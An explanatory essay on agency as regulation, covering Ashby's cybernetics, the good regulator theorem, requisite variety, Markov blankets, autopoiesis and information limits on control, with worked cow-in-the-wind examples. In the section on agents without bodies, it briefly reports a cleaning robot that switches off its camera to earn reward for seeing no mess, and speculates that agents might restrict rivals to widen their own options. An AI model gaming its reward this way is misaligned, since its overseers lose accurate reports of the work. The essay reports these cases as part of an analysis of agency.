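# Agents as regulators: boundaries, causal models and self-evidencing

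## What does it mean to call an agent a regulator?

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, a regulator is the part of a system whose responses counteract disturbances so that some outcome stays within bounds. An argument that began with cyberneticians in the mid-twentieth century holds that agents must be regulators, because an animal, or anything else that acts and lasts, survives only by continually opposing what would destroy it. Control theorists, neuroscientists, philosophers and people who study artificial agents have since added to the argument.

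In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) use a cow in an icy wind as an example of regulation. The wind carries heat away from the skin, and if nothing opposed it, the blood would cool until the organs failed. In their account, which reflects the physiology of 1970, a centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when the blood cools, but this reflex is only a reserve. Usually the nerves of the skin respond to the cold first, and the extra heat comes so early that a thermometer in the brain shows a rise with no fall before it.

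The wind is the disturbance (D). The regulated system (S) is the rest of the process that settles the blood's temperature, here the loss of heat through skin and tissue. The nervous system, with the heat production it controls, is the regulator (R). Blood temperature is the outcome (Z), and the temperatures at which the cow stays alive and well form the set of acceptable outcomes, or good set (G). The same five parts turn up in cases that have little else in common:

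| Part | Cow in the wind | Hunter shooting at a pheasant | Thermostat in a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (D) | cold wind | the bird's angle, gusts, the hunter's posture | weather, an open door |
| Regulated system (S) | loss of body heat | motion of bird and gun | loss of heat from the room |
| Regulator (R) | nervous system and heat production | processes in the hunter's brain | thermostat and heater |
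| Outcome (Z) | blood temperature | where the shot goes | room temperature |
| Good set (G) | temperatures the cow can live with | the shot hits the bird | 19 to 25 °C |

Conant and Ashby, who also give the hunter example, describe the relation between the parts with three mappings. φ maps each disturbance to an event in S, ρ maps each disturbance to a response of R, and ψ maps a response and an event together to an outcome. R is a good regulator if ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every disturbance d.

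For example, suppose winds of strength 0, 1, 2 and 3 remove that many units of heat from the cow, and each unit of heat it gains or loses overall changes its temperature by one degree. It can survive a change of at most one degree either way. If it always makes one extra unit of heat, its temperature changes by +1, 0, −1 or −2 degrees, and the strongest wind kills it. No other constant response does better, because the four outcomes always spread over three degrees and the survivable range spans only two. If the cow instead makes as much extra heat as the wind removes, its temperature stays the same.

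### The argument in five steps

1. An agent persists under disturbance. Cold, blows, predators and wear act on it all the time, and it remains the kind of thing it is.
2. Persisting requires regulation. Unopposed, the disturbances would sooner or later carry the agent out of its viability region, the set of states in which it still exists as that kind of thing. Some part of it must therefore oppose them.
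3. Good regulation requires a model, something that stands in for the system under regulation.
4. The model must be causal. An agent that chooses what to do needs to know what would follow from each choice, and a record of what usually accompanies what does not supply that.
5. The boundary across which all this happens is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens the inside of the agent off from the outside. The agent's activity keeps the boundary in being, and so counts as evidence for the agent's own existence.

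The first two steps are Ashby's. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that natural selection favours genes that put a regulator between the dangers of the world and an organism's "essential variables", the quantities that must stay within limits for it to survive. Conant and Ashby supplied the third step in a theorem about the simplest of the best possible regulators. Wentworth, who works in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is), judged that theorem much weaker than its title suggests, and in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) he gave conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The fourth step comes from the theory of causal inference, applied to agents whose environment changes.

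For the fifth, the blanket comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His *Life as we know it* (2013) argued that a system with such a boundary will appear to model its world and act on it so as to preserve itself. The term for the last clause, "self-evidencing", comes from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. His *The self-evidencing brain* took it from Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation, and his later book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, argues that self-evidencing is what makes something an agent. In agent foundations, Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines living systems using a related kind of boundary.

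Friston's reasoning runs against the order of the steps in the chain. It starts from the boundary, not from step four, and arrives at something that looks like regulation. The word "model" also changes its meaning from author to author, so a proof about one kind of model does not automatically apply to the others. For Conant and Ashby, a model is a mapping from the states of S to the responses of R. For Wentworth, it is a probability distribution over those states, which the regulator stores until it needs it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use the word for beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the regulator.

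### Entropy, causes and blankets

Conant and Ashby ultimately measure success by entropy rather than by the good set. Entropy is Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), in bits. If the four winds are equally likely, a cow that never responds has four equally likely temperatures, so the entropy is 2 bits. The cow that matches the wind always has the same temperature, so the entropy is 0 bits. If a cow's nerves distinguish only weak winds (0 and 1) from strong ones (2 and 3), and it makes 0 units in weak winds and 2 in strong ones, its temperature is 0 or −1 equally often, and the entropy is 1 bit. Entropy is also average surprise, where the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. An observation with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits of surprise.

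They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can sort but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. In his earlier book, Ashby wrote that a good thermostat must hold the temperature within close limits and that these must be the desired limits. Entropy captures only the first requirement, so it doesn't distinguish the steady temperature of a living animal from that of a carcass in a cold store.

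The later steps need some terms for how variables are related. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, two cows stand in a field where half of all days are windy. Each cow shivers with probability 0.8 on a windy day and 0.2 on a calm one, regardless of whether the other shivers. Someone who sees the first cow shivering, without knowing whether it is windy, should raise the probability that the second is shivering from 0.5 to 0.68. If they already know it is windy, that probability is 0.8 whether or not the first cow shivers.

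A directed graph of causes shows such a situation with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Here, an arrow runs from the wind to each cow. There is no arrow between the cows because neither cow's shivering affects the other's. Such graphs may not contain loops, but regulation involves a loop of cause and effect. The standard remedy is to draw every variable once for each moment. Virgo and colleagues describe an agent in its environment this way. The agent's state determines its action, the action changes the environment, the environment produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state at the next moment.

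The graph lets us distinguish an intervention from an observation. Observing that the first cow shivers raises the probability of wind from 0.5 to 0.8. An intervention sets the variable from outside, for example with a drug that makes the cow shiver in any weather. The drug cuts the arrow from the wind to that cow, so its shivering is no longer evidence of wind, and the probabilities of wind and of the second cow shivering both stay at 0.5. A table of how often the cows shiver together gives only the probability that the second cow shivers when the first is seen to shiver, which is 0.68. Working out the effect of the drug requires the graph, and in this sense a causal model contains more than a statistical one.

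The last tool is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for graphs of this kind. The blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and the children's other parents. Given the values of these variables, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph.

We can extend the single-cow example by adding a variable at each end. A weather front causes the wind, which affects both heat loss and heat production. These two determine the blood temperature, which we suppose affects the milk yield. The blanket of heat production is then the wind (its parent), the blood temperature (its child) and the heat loss (the child's other parent). The front and the milk yield fall outside the blanket, so someone who knows the three variables in it learns nothing more about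 heat production from either.

A variable's Markov blanket includes its parents and children, but the reason for including its children's other parents is less obvious. Suppose the wind is strong and a cow's blood temperature is steady. If the cow has a wet coat, and so is losing more heat than usual, it must also be making more heat than usual. Heat loss is therefore informative about heat production once their common effect, blood temperature, is known, even though neither causes the other. If the blanket for heat production left out heat loss, variables outside the blanket, such as the wetness of the coat, could still be informative about heat production.

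A variable can have many blankets, since adding another variable to a blanket gives a new one. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, uses Pearl's term "Markov boundary" only for a blanket from which no variable can be removed. In both cases, the blanket belongs to a variable in a graph. Friston makes the further claim that the surface of a cell, or the skin of a cow, is a blanket in the same sense.

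### Regulating the room and regulating oneself

A thermostat regulates something other than itself. If the heater fails and the room drops to 10 °C, the thermostat has regulated badly but remains intact. A cow, however, regulates a property of itself, and it dies if that regulation fails for long enough. The argument depends on this distinction because only the second kind of regulation bears directly on whether the regulator persists.

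Ashby used a mouse and a cat to explain what success means in the second kind. The mouse has possible states M₁ to Mₙ, of which M₁ to Mₖ count as a living mouse. The living states include having only one ear but not being in four pieces. The cat's attack is an operation that turns one state into another, and the mouse survives if it starts in the living set and the operation leaves it there. For an organism, the living states are those in which its essential variables lie within physiological limits. Staying alive then means staying in a set, so the mathematics of stability applies to it.

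Virgo and colleagues cover both kinds with one definition. Let x be the state of the agent and y the state of its environment, and let the good set be a set of pairs (x, y). For the thermostat, it contains every pair in which y is a room between 19 and 25 °C, whatever the state of the device. For an organism, it contains every pair in which x has a suitable body temperature, whatever the state of its environment. The cases differ in whether the regulated outcome lies in the environment or in the agent. This is separate from where the action takes effect, since a cow that walks behind a wall changes its surroundings to regulate itself. Ashby went further and allowed the regulator to include parts of the environment, such as the rabbit's burrow or the hermit crab's shell.

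Calling an agent a regulator leaves open where the regulator's boundary lies. For Conant and Ashby, the regulator is one part of a larger whole, and in the cow's case much of the regulated system is the cow's own body. Virgo and colleagues draw the boundary between the whole animal and the world. The choice affects what step three requires, because under Conant and Ashby's division, a model of what the cow regulates would be largely a model of its own body. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain must model its environment. Virgo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own definitions. Whether the agent regulates its surroundings or itself, the model that an observer can attribute to it is a model of its environment.

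A thermostat's owner decides what belongs in its good set. Virgo and colleagues say much the same about organisms. The coupled motion of cow and weather is a physical fact, but an observer supplies the good set, perhaps as shorthand for a hypothesis about the cow's evolutionary history. Their definition is nearly symmetrical between agent and environment, and the cow counts as the regulator, and the weather as what it contends with, because the observer chooses to treat the cow as having a goal.

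Critch tries to put the standard into the system itself. He defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence inward, and others carry it outward. The boundary and interior together make decisions that perpetuate the system's defining properties. The definition is deliberately circular, since one of those properties is that the system makes such decisions.

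## Must everything that persists regulate itself?

The first two steps of the argument depend on what counts as survival. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) tested for survival by whether the essential variables stay within their limits, and he wanted this test to distinguish a live horse from a dead one objectively. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one makes no difference to his survival.

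Ashby suggested finding the essential variables by displacing different variables in animals and watching what follows. Some displacements fade, while others set off deviations that grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Essential variables also tend to fail together. For example, once a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. Ashby expected the test to rank variables roughly by importance rather than divide them neatly into essential and inessential. He also assumed that an animal's species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are.

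Ashby called any behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. One of his examples is blood glucose. He said the tissues starve if it falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 per cent. Below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also gets hungry and eats. When the level is too high, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood. Ashby also applied this test to civilised life, going through the parts of a motor car to show how the roof, springs and brakes each protect some variable in the passenger's body.

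### Shocks and corrections

Ashby thought survival required such mechanisms because the environment, "and even the drift of time", can push the essential variables without limit. Suppose, for example, that a variable starts at 0 and the animal dies if it reaches 10 or −10. At each step, a random shock adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability.

The variable wanders away from zero even though the shocks average zero. From a value x it moves to x + 1 or x − 1, and the squares of those two numbers average x² + 1, so each step adds 1 to the expected square of the deviation. The animal dies when that square reaches 100, which takes 100 steps on average.

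Suppose the animal removes half of the deviation before each shock. In the worst case, every shock has the same sign, and the deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2 but never reaching it. If the animal removes a fraction c of the deviation each time, the deviation always stays below 1/c. Removing a tenth is therefore just enough to keep the animal alive indefinitely. If it removes only a twentieth, fourteen shocks in a row in the same direction will take the deviation from 0 past the limit. Such a run is rare, but something like it will happen over a long enough life.

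These guarantees hold only because the shocks have a maximum size. A single shock of 12 kills the animal, however well it corrected the earlier ones. Ashby accepted this and wrote that a stabilising mechanism "promotes, but does not guarantee, survival".

### Ultrastability and the homeostat

A correction helps only if it is in the right direction. If the animal mistakenly adds half of the deviation at each step, a deviation of 1 grows past 10 in six steps, even with no more shocks. Ashby's example of an animal with the wrong responses was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time, which may stalk the fire, sniff it or walk into it. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and away when it flares up. Ashby wanted to know how a machine could get from the wrong responses to the right ones without anyone adjusting it.

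Ashby's answer was a second layer of feedback. The first layer is the system's ordinary way of responding. The second does nothing while the variables stay within bounds. When one of them reaches a critical value, the second layer changes the way the system responds, more or less at random, and keeps changing it until the variables stay within bounds. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet and sends the other three a current proportional to that magnet's deviation from the centre. The incoming currents turn the magnets, and the settings on each connection fix the direction and strength of the effect. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a push, and with others they swing away faster and faster. When a magnet is about 45 degrees off centre, a relay closes and a switch moves to new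 settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations.

In a run with one unit, the operator reversed a connection so that the magnet's responses drove it away from the centre. The switch moved once, to a setting that brought the magnet back. After a second reversal, three new settings failed before a fourth worked. In a run with two units, the operator reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The machine happened to reverse the second unit's effect on the first, which cancelled the change.

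The homeostat therefore recovers from a change that its designer did not specifically prepare it for. But Ashby noted that stability needs more careful coordination as the number of variables grows, so a random setting becomes less likely to work. An animal also has to start trying new responses well before it reaches a fatal limit. In lecture slides on ultrastability, the cognitive scientist Di Paolo (2006) wrote that the theory explains adaptation well if organisms face frequent small shocks and occasional lasting changes, but that the mechanisms in real organisms remained to be specified.

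### The rock, the flame and the cell

Ashby's case covers things that are easy to push out of bounds. It doesn't follow that everything that lasts regulates itself, and a stone is the obvious counterexample. Ashby quoted earlier statements of his view, including one by the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who held that any material system exists only while its internal forces balance the external ones, and that this is as true of a stone as of an animal. A squeezed stone does push back, as a pendulum does when someone pulls it aside. If every restoring force counts as regulation, the premise covers the stone, but we learn very little about agents from it.

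Ashby accepted that result. In *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Nave (2022) quotes a later paper in which Ashby wrote that every machine performs an act of selection as it goes to equilibrium, and that interesting cases differ from trivial ones only in scale. She objects that either everything would then have goals and agency or nothing would.

The narrower definition of a regulator, which requires a part that responds to disturbances, seems better. By that definition, a rock persists without regulating itself. It lasts because most of what hits it is tiny compared with what would break it. In the random-shock calculation, the average number of steps to reach the limit is the square of the ratio of the limit to the shock size, so limits of 10 and shocks of one thousandth give 100 million steps. The rock still wears away, because it doesn't repair damage.

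A candle flame lasts only while it burns, because its own heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) treats fire as a minimal form of life because, once lit, it sustains its own activity and grows when conditions allow. In a well-laid fire, the heat also helps to draw in air at the bottom and send smoke out at the top. But no part of a flame detects a draught and acts to oppose it. So something can depend on constant activity while doing very little regulation.

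A cell works constantly too, and it also regulates. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for what they thought made a cell distinctive. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts, including its boundary. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together so that they can work, and the enzymes make the material that repairs the membrane.

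Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, describe the general pattern as a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is precarious if it would break down without those relations. Nave shows what precariousness adds by comparing a cell with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which works to keep the power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity, so it would stop in a long blackout, but its chips and wires would survive and it could restart when the power came back. A cell without energy loses its structure, because its enzymes and membrane fall apart unless its own activity keeps replacing them.

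Dormant organisms complicate this contrast. A bacterial spore can survive for years with hardly any metabolism and then germinate. While dormant, it persists mainly by being tough, as a rock does. Precariousness is therefore a feature of active life, but perhaps not of every stage of every organism's life.

Where homeostasis does apply, precariousness helps to explain what sets its limits. Nave cites the philosophers Mossio and Bich, who point out that homeostasis is defined the same way whether a designer chooses the range or the system's own existence depends on it. A cell, unlike a thermostat, has to stay in states that let it keep producing itself, whatever an observer would prefer.

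But self-production doesn't by itself explain regulation. As Nave reports, Di Paolo argued that a network either produces itself or has stopped, and once it has stopped it is too late to respond. A bacterium that swims away from a poison acts before its metabolism fails. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a sensitivity to trends that would end in breakdown if they continued. This brings back Ashby's idea of keeping a variable within limits, since the organism has to respond to how close it is to breaking down.

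### Organisms that change what they are

Nave has a more basic objection to any account that defines an organism by what it holds constant. Her main target is Friston's free energy framework, which she reads as reviving Ashby's view that survival is stability. She thinks the framework assumes that each part of an organism keeps returning to the same states with the same frequency, and that the parts keep affecting each other in the same way. She argues that organisms violate both conditions and depend on doing so to survive. They replace their material and develop new kinds of behaviour that nobody could have listed in advance.

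Metamorphosis, for example, changes the limits within which an animal can survive. A tadpole left on a river bank soon dies, while a frog can sit there for hours. Ashby's rule that the species fixes the list therefore fails for frogs, or at least needs a separate list for each stage of life. Critics of the free energy principle also cite the growth of embryos and symbiosis, in which two organisms come to live as partners.

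Nave thinks organisms are better understood as processes than as things with permanent defining properties. To find out whether a frog is the same animal as an earlier tadpole, we would follow the tadpole through time and check whether each stage produced the next, without requiring any feature to be present throughout.

One answer is that the concept of stability always allowed for change. Ashby pointed out that a good thermostat reacts vigorously to keep the temperature steady, and the homeostat changes its own connections to keep its magnets near the centre. This accounts for changes in behaviour, but Nave's objection also applies to the variables that the behaviour is supposed to keep stable.

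Kiverstein and colleagues offer another answer to a similar objection from Di Paolo and other critics. They suggest that the relevant systems are metastable, meaning that the systems keep approaching familiar patterns of activity without settling into any of them. Such a system can revisit its usual states on average and still learn in a way that depends on its history. They admit that, as far as they know, no one has yet built the models that would show this within the free energy framework. Even if someone did, it isn't clear that a system that keeps returning to familiar patterns could also acquire entirely new ones.

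The best reply is probably to let the list of essential variables change over time. The tadpole and the frog each have variables that they must keep within limits. Nave allows for this, since she accepts that an organism may meet the stability conditions for some period. Regulation needs only the current limits, so the tadpole can keep itself alive even if no one yet knows what the frog's limits will be.

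This reply preserves the claim that organisms must regulate, but it means that a fixed list of essential variables can no longer define an organism. Something else has to connect the successive lists, and the obvious candidate is continuing self-production, which is close to Nave's own view. Nave resists treating self-production as the organism's one permanent essential variable, because it has no range of acceptable values and because feedback can steady an organisation only if that organisation already exists.

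### Agents with no body to maintain

A computer program can stop for a week and resume where it left off. If a software agent persists by regulating itself, it must maintain something other than a body. One candidate is its goal, which is intact if the agent still ranks outcomes the same way. Another is the memory that lets it build on earlier work. It also needs to keep its ability to act, which may depend on computing time, a network connection and permission to use certain tools.

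An agent's goal, memory and ability to act can fail separately. Someone who edits an assistant's instructions may change its goal and leave its memory alone, and someone who cancels its password removes much of its ability to act without changing either. Ashby's test for essential variables still makes sense here. A wrong entry in the agent's records might get corrected the next day, or it might cause further errors until nothing in the records is reliable. Often, though, engineers correct the error by restoring a saved copy. The agent then persists because people maintain it, much as they maintain a car.

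Kiverstein and colleagues discuss an approach, first proposed by Di Paolo, that replaces metabolism with habits. A robot might acquire a pattern of moving and sensing that keeps itself going, because each movement produces the sensations that lead to the next. The robot would maintain this pattern, and its actions could be good or bad for the pattern. This avoids the difficulty of building a machine that makes its own parts. It is disputed whether a habit can matter to a robot as food matters to an animal, since the robot's hardware survives if the habit disappears.

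Some recent authors think that real agency requires more vulnerability than this. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes building mortal agents, whose sensors, decision-making and means of action can stop working in a way that no outside reset can reverse. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards over many attempts, reaching an end state usually starts another attempt. A mortal agent would drift towards permanent failure unless it acted to avoid it, so it would need a homeostatic drive.

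The paper adds that an agent concerned with the distant future should keep its options open. It measures this with empowerment, roughly the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose a robot can choose among four doors, each leading to a different room. If it picks each door equally often, its choice carries 2 bits of information about where it ends up. If damage leaves it able to reach only two rooms, its choice can carry at most 1 bit. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0.

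Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such agents would learn causal models that work in new situations, and might come to protect others whose survival widens their own options. These are still predictions, because the paper offers only an argument and a framework for testing it. The prediction about protecting others seems especially uncertain because it relies on the agents needing one another. An agent that gains more by restricting its rivals would have the opposite incentive. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that restricting others often backfires over long periods, but it may not backfire often enough to remove that incentive.

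Kiefer's requirement is stricter because he thinks simulating mortality in software would not be enough. A digital computer suppresses small physical fluctuations so that its code runs exactly as written, whereas living things use these fluctuations to generate action. He concludes that only a system whose computation is inseparable from its physical body can have motives of its own. He connects the lack of such motives with failures like that of a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess. But a badly chosen reward could produce that failure in many kinds of learner, so the example is weak evidence that the robot needs a mortal body.

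Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, emphasise where goals come from. They contrast living systems, which generate their goals through their own regulation, with artificial systems, whose organisation serves objectives that someone else specified. One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its respiration genes when its surroundings get warmer, before oxygen falls. When warming is no longer followed by a fall in oxygen, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response.

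The main difficulty for all these views is that an agent can pursue a goal that ends its own existence. Suppose a space probe's only goal is to obtain readings from a planet's atmosphere. If it dives, it will certainly burn up but has a 90 per cent chance of sending the readings back. If it stays in orbit, it will survive but has only a 50 per cent chance. Given its goal, the probe should dive. It seems odd to treat it as an agent throughout the journey and then say this choice shows it wasn't one.

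The probe does have to regulate itself on the way. Suppose the journey has 100 stages, with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal fault at each. The probability that it arrives is then about 0.37. If its corrections reduce the chance of a fatal fault to 0.1 per cent at each stage, that probability rises to about 0.90. This supports the weaker premise that an agent must maintain whatever its goal depends on while it pursues that goal.

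Horibe and Suzuki could answer that engineers gave the probe its goal, so the example isn't a case of full agency. But living things also act in ways that kill them. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and no engineer gave it that behaviour. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and he restricted his survival test mainly to simpler creatures. Even for them, he excluded behaviour that preserves the species rather than the individual.

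Kiefer also denies that agency is a drive to preserve oneself above all else, at least if "self" is understood narrowly. If it is understood more widely, we could say that the bee preserves itself by preserving its colony. But we could say the same of the probe if we counted its readings as part of its self. Without an independent way to decide what belongs to an agent's self, the claim that agents maintain themselves would fit any goal.

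## How much must a regulator sense and be able to do?

To maintain anything, an agent needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong. Ashby stated this precisely in his law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities. He treated regulation as a game on a table in which the disturbance determines the row, the regulator chooses the column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome.

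In this version of the example of the cow in the wind, the units of heat are the same as before, but the winds range in strength from 0 to 7. The cow can only make no extra heat or make four units.

| Wind | Change with no extra heat | Change with four units | Change if the cow makes four units only in winds of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
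| 3 | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | −7 | −3 | −3 |

The cow reduces the number of possible outcomes from eight to four by saving its extra heat for the strong winds. Four is the minimum because each response gives a different outcome in each wind, so two responses can produce the same outcome in at most two of the eight winds. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes.

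By a similar count, the cow needs at least three responses if it can survive a change of at most one degree either way, because each response can deal with at most three of the eight winds. Three are enough if it makes 1 unit in winds 0 to 2, 4 units in winds 3 to 5, and 7 units in winds 6 and 7.

### The law in bits

Stated in terms of entropy, the law also covers disturbances with unequal probabilities and regulators with imperfect senses. The conditional entropy H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for someone who knows the response. The mutual information I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance.

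Assume again that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Someone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome, and the outcome from the disturbance. So H(Z|R) = H(D|R).
2. By the definition of mutual information, H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).
3. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R).

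Together these give H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R). Eight equally likely winds have 3 bits of entropy. A cow that learns only whether the wind is weak or strong gains 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits of variation in its temperature. The last column of the table has four equally likely outcomes, which is 2 bits, so it reaches this minimum.

Both sensing and acting limit I(D;R). If the cow senses every wind perfectly but has only two responses, its response can carry at most 1 bit about the wind. The limit is the same if it has eight levels of heat production but its nerves only distinguish weak wind from strong. Staying within one degree of normal restricts the cow's temperature to three values, which have at most 1.58 bits of entropy, so its response must carry at least 1.42 bits about the wind.

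Ashby's simplest formula uses the entropy of the responses, H(R), instead of I(D;R). The two are equal if the disturbance determines the response, a condition that *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) also notes. They differ if the cow tosses a coin to decide whether to make four units of heat. Its responses then have 1 bit of entropy but carry no information about the wind, and its temperature has 3.5 bits of entropy, compared with 3 bits if it does nothing.

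A regulator can receive real information of the wrong kind. Suppose the cow's nerves register only whether the wind's strength is even or odd. If the cow makes one unit of heat in odd winds and none in even ones, its temperature changes by 0, −2, −4 or −6 degrees. The variation is again 2 bits, but the worst drop is twice as large as before. The law limits how far a regulator can reduce variation, but it doesn't identify which information would keep an animal alive.

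### When the surroundings absorb disturbances

The proof fails if different disturbances have the same effect. Suppose the cow grows a thick coat, so that winds 0 and 1 remove no heat, winds 2 and 3 remove one unit, and so on up to three units. If the cow doesn't respond to the wind, it now has four possible outcomes instead of eight. If it makes two units of heat in winds of 4 or more, it has only two possible outcomes, which is 1 bit of variation.

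Ashby allowed for this by subtracting another term, K, the number of bits that the surroundings can absorb by themselves. The law becomes H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K. Here K is 1 bit, and 3 − 1 − 1 gives the 1 bit that remains. For a rock, K is so large that a regulator usually has nothing left to do.

People often quote a stronger version of the law, in which a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states this version for active controllers. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn reject it as a general rule because it ignores K. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. Repetition probably explains part of its success, since ten choices between two actions allow 1,024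 sequences.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is only "a limited tautology", and that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers overlook good options. Ashby had already accepted that the law doesn't depend on experiment, comparing it with the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't. Experiments are still needed to find out what the table looks like for a real animal or machine, including how much its surroundings absorb. Dewhurst's warning seems right, since a designer who thinks only about adding responses might forget about insulation.

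### What a bit of measurement buys

Ashby's law concerns information about disturbances. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related result in 2000 about information on the state of the system itself. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's choice of action. An open-loop controller chooses without looking at X, while a closed-loop controller measures X first. Their result is

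H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy available without measurement. Each bit of measurement therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the 1 bit of entropy. With a perfect sensor, it can flip the state only when the state is 1, so the system always ends at 0. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes 0.53 bits of entropy. If the controller could instead reset either state to 0, it would need no information about the state to remove all the entropy.

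*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, specifies that ΔH_open in this result must be the largest entropy reduction that any action could achieve from any starting distribution, even if the system's actual distribution is different. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. The other sends 3 and 4 to state 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Without measurement, either action reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5.

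A controller that learns which pair contains the state gains 1 bit of information. It can then always choose the action that leads to state 1, which removes all 2 bits. This is more than the sum of the 0.5 bits it could remove without measurement and the 1 bit it gained by measuring. The theorem still holds because either action would remove a full bit from a system that started somewhere in the pair that action merges.

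The proof relies on the same idea. Once the controller has a reading, it acts like an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of states. It can therefore reduce the remaining entropy, H(X|C), by at most ΔH_open on average. As in Ashby's proof, the final entropy for someone who doesn't know the controller's choice can't be lower than H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

A controller can also waste information. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, the state varies around zero, and the controller subtracts a noisy sensor reading from it. If the state and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the reading carries half a bit of information about the state. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the original variation with equally large noise, so the state's entropy doesn't fall. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance, which lowers the entropy by the full half bit.

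The bound applies to a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the bound's extension to several steps very weak, partly because adding up the information at each step ignores correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd's version for continuous control counts only the information that the controller's history doesn't already supply.

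In chaotic systems, small differences in position grow. If every available action at least doubles the range of possible positions at each step, the controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step just to stop the range from growing. In a simulation of one such system, small adjustments kept it near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as the adjustments stopped. An agent facing similar instability would need a continuing supply of information.

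Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to convex costs, such as the squared distance from a target, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites related work that found that the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control fluctuations in its molecules.

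### Reacting to the error or to its cause

Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, distinguished error-controlled regulators, which react once the outcome has moved, from cause-controlled ones, which react to the disturbance. An incubator described in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* is error-controlled, because a capsule swells and reduces the gas flame when the incubator gets too warm. Shivering can work either way, because an animal may shiver after its temperature falls or at the sight of something that will make it cold.

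The cow in icy air uses both error control, through the centre in its brain, and cause control, through the nerves in its skin. Conant and Ashby argued that only cause control could be perfect.

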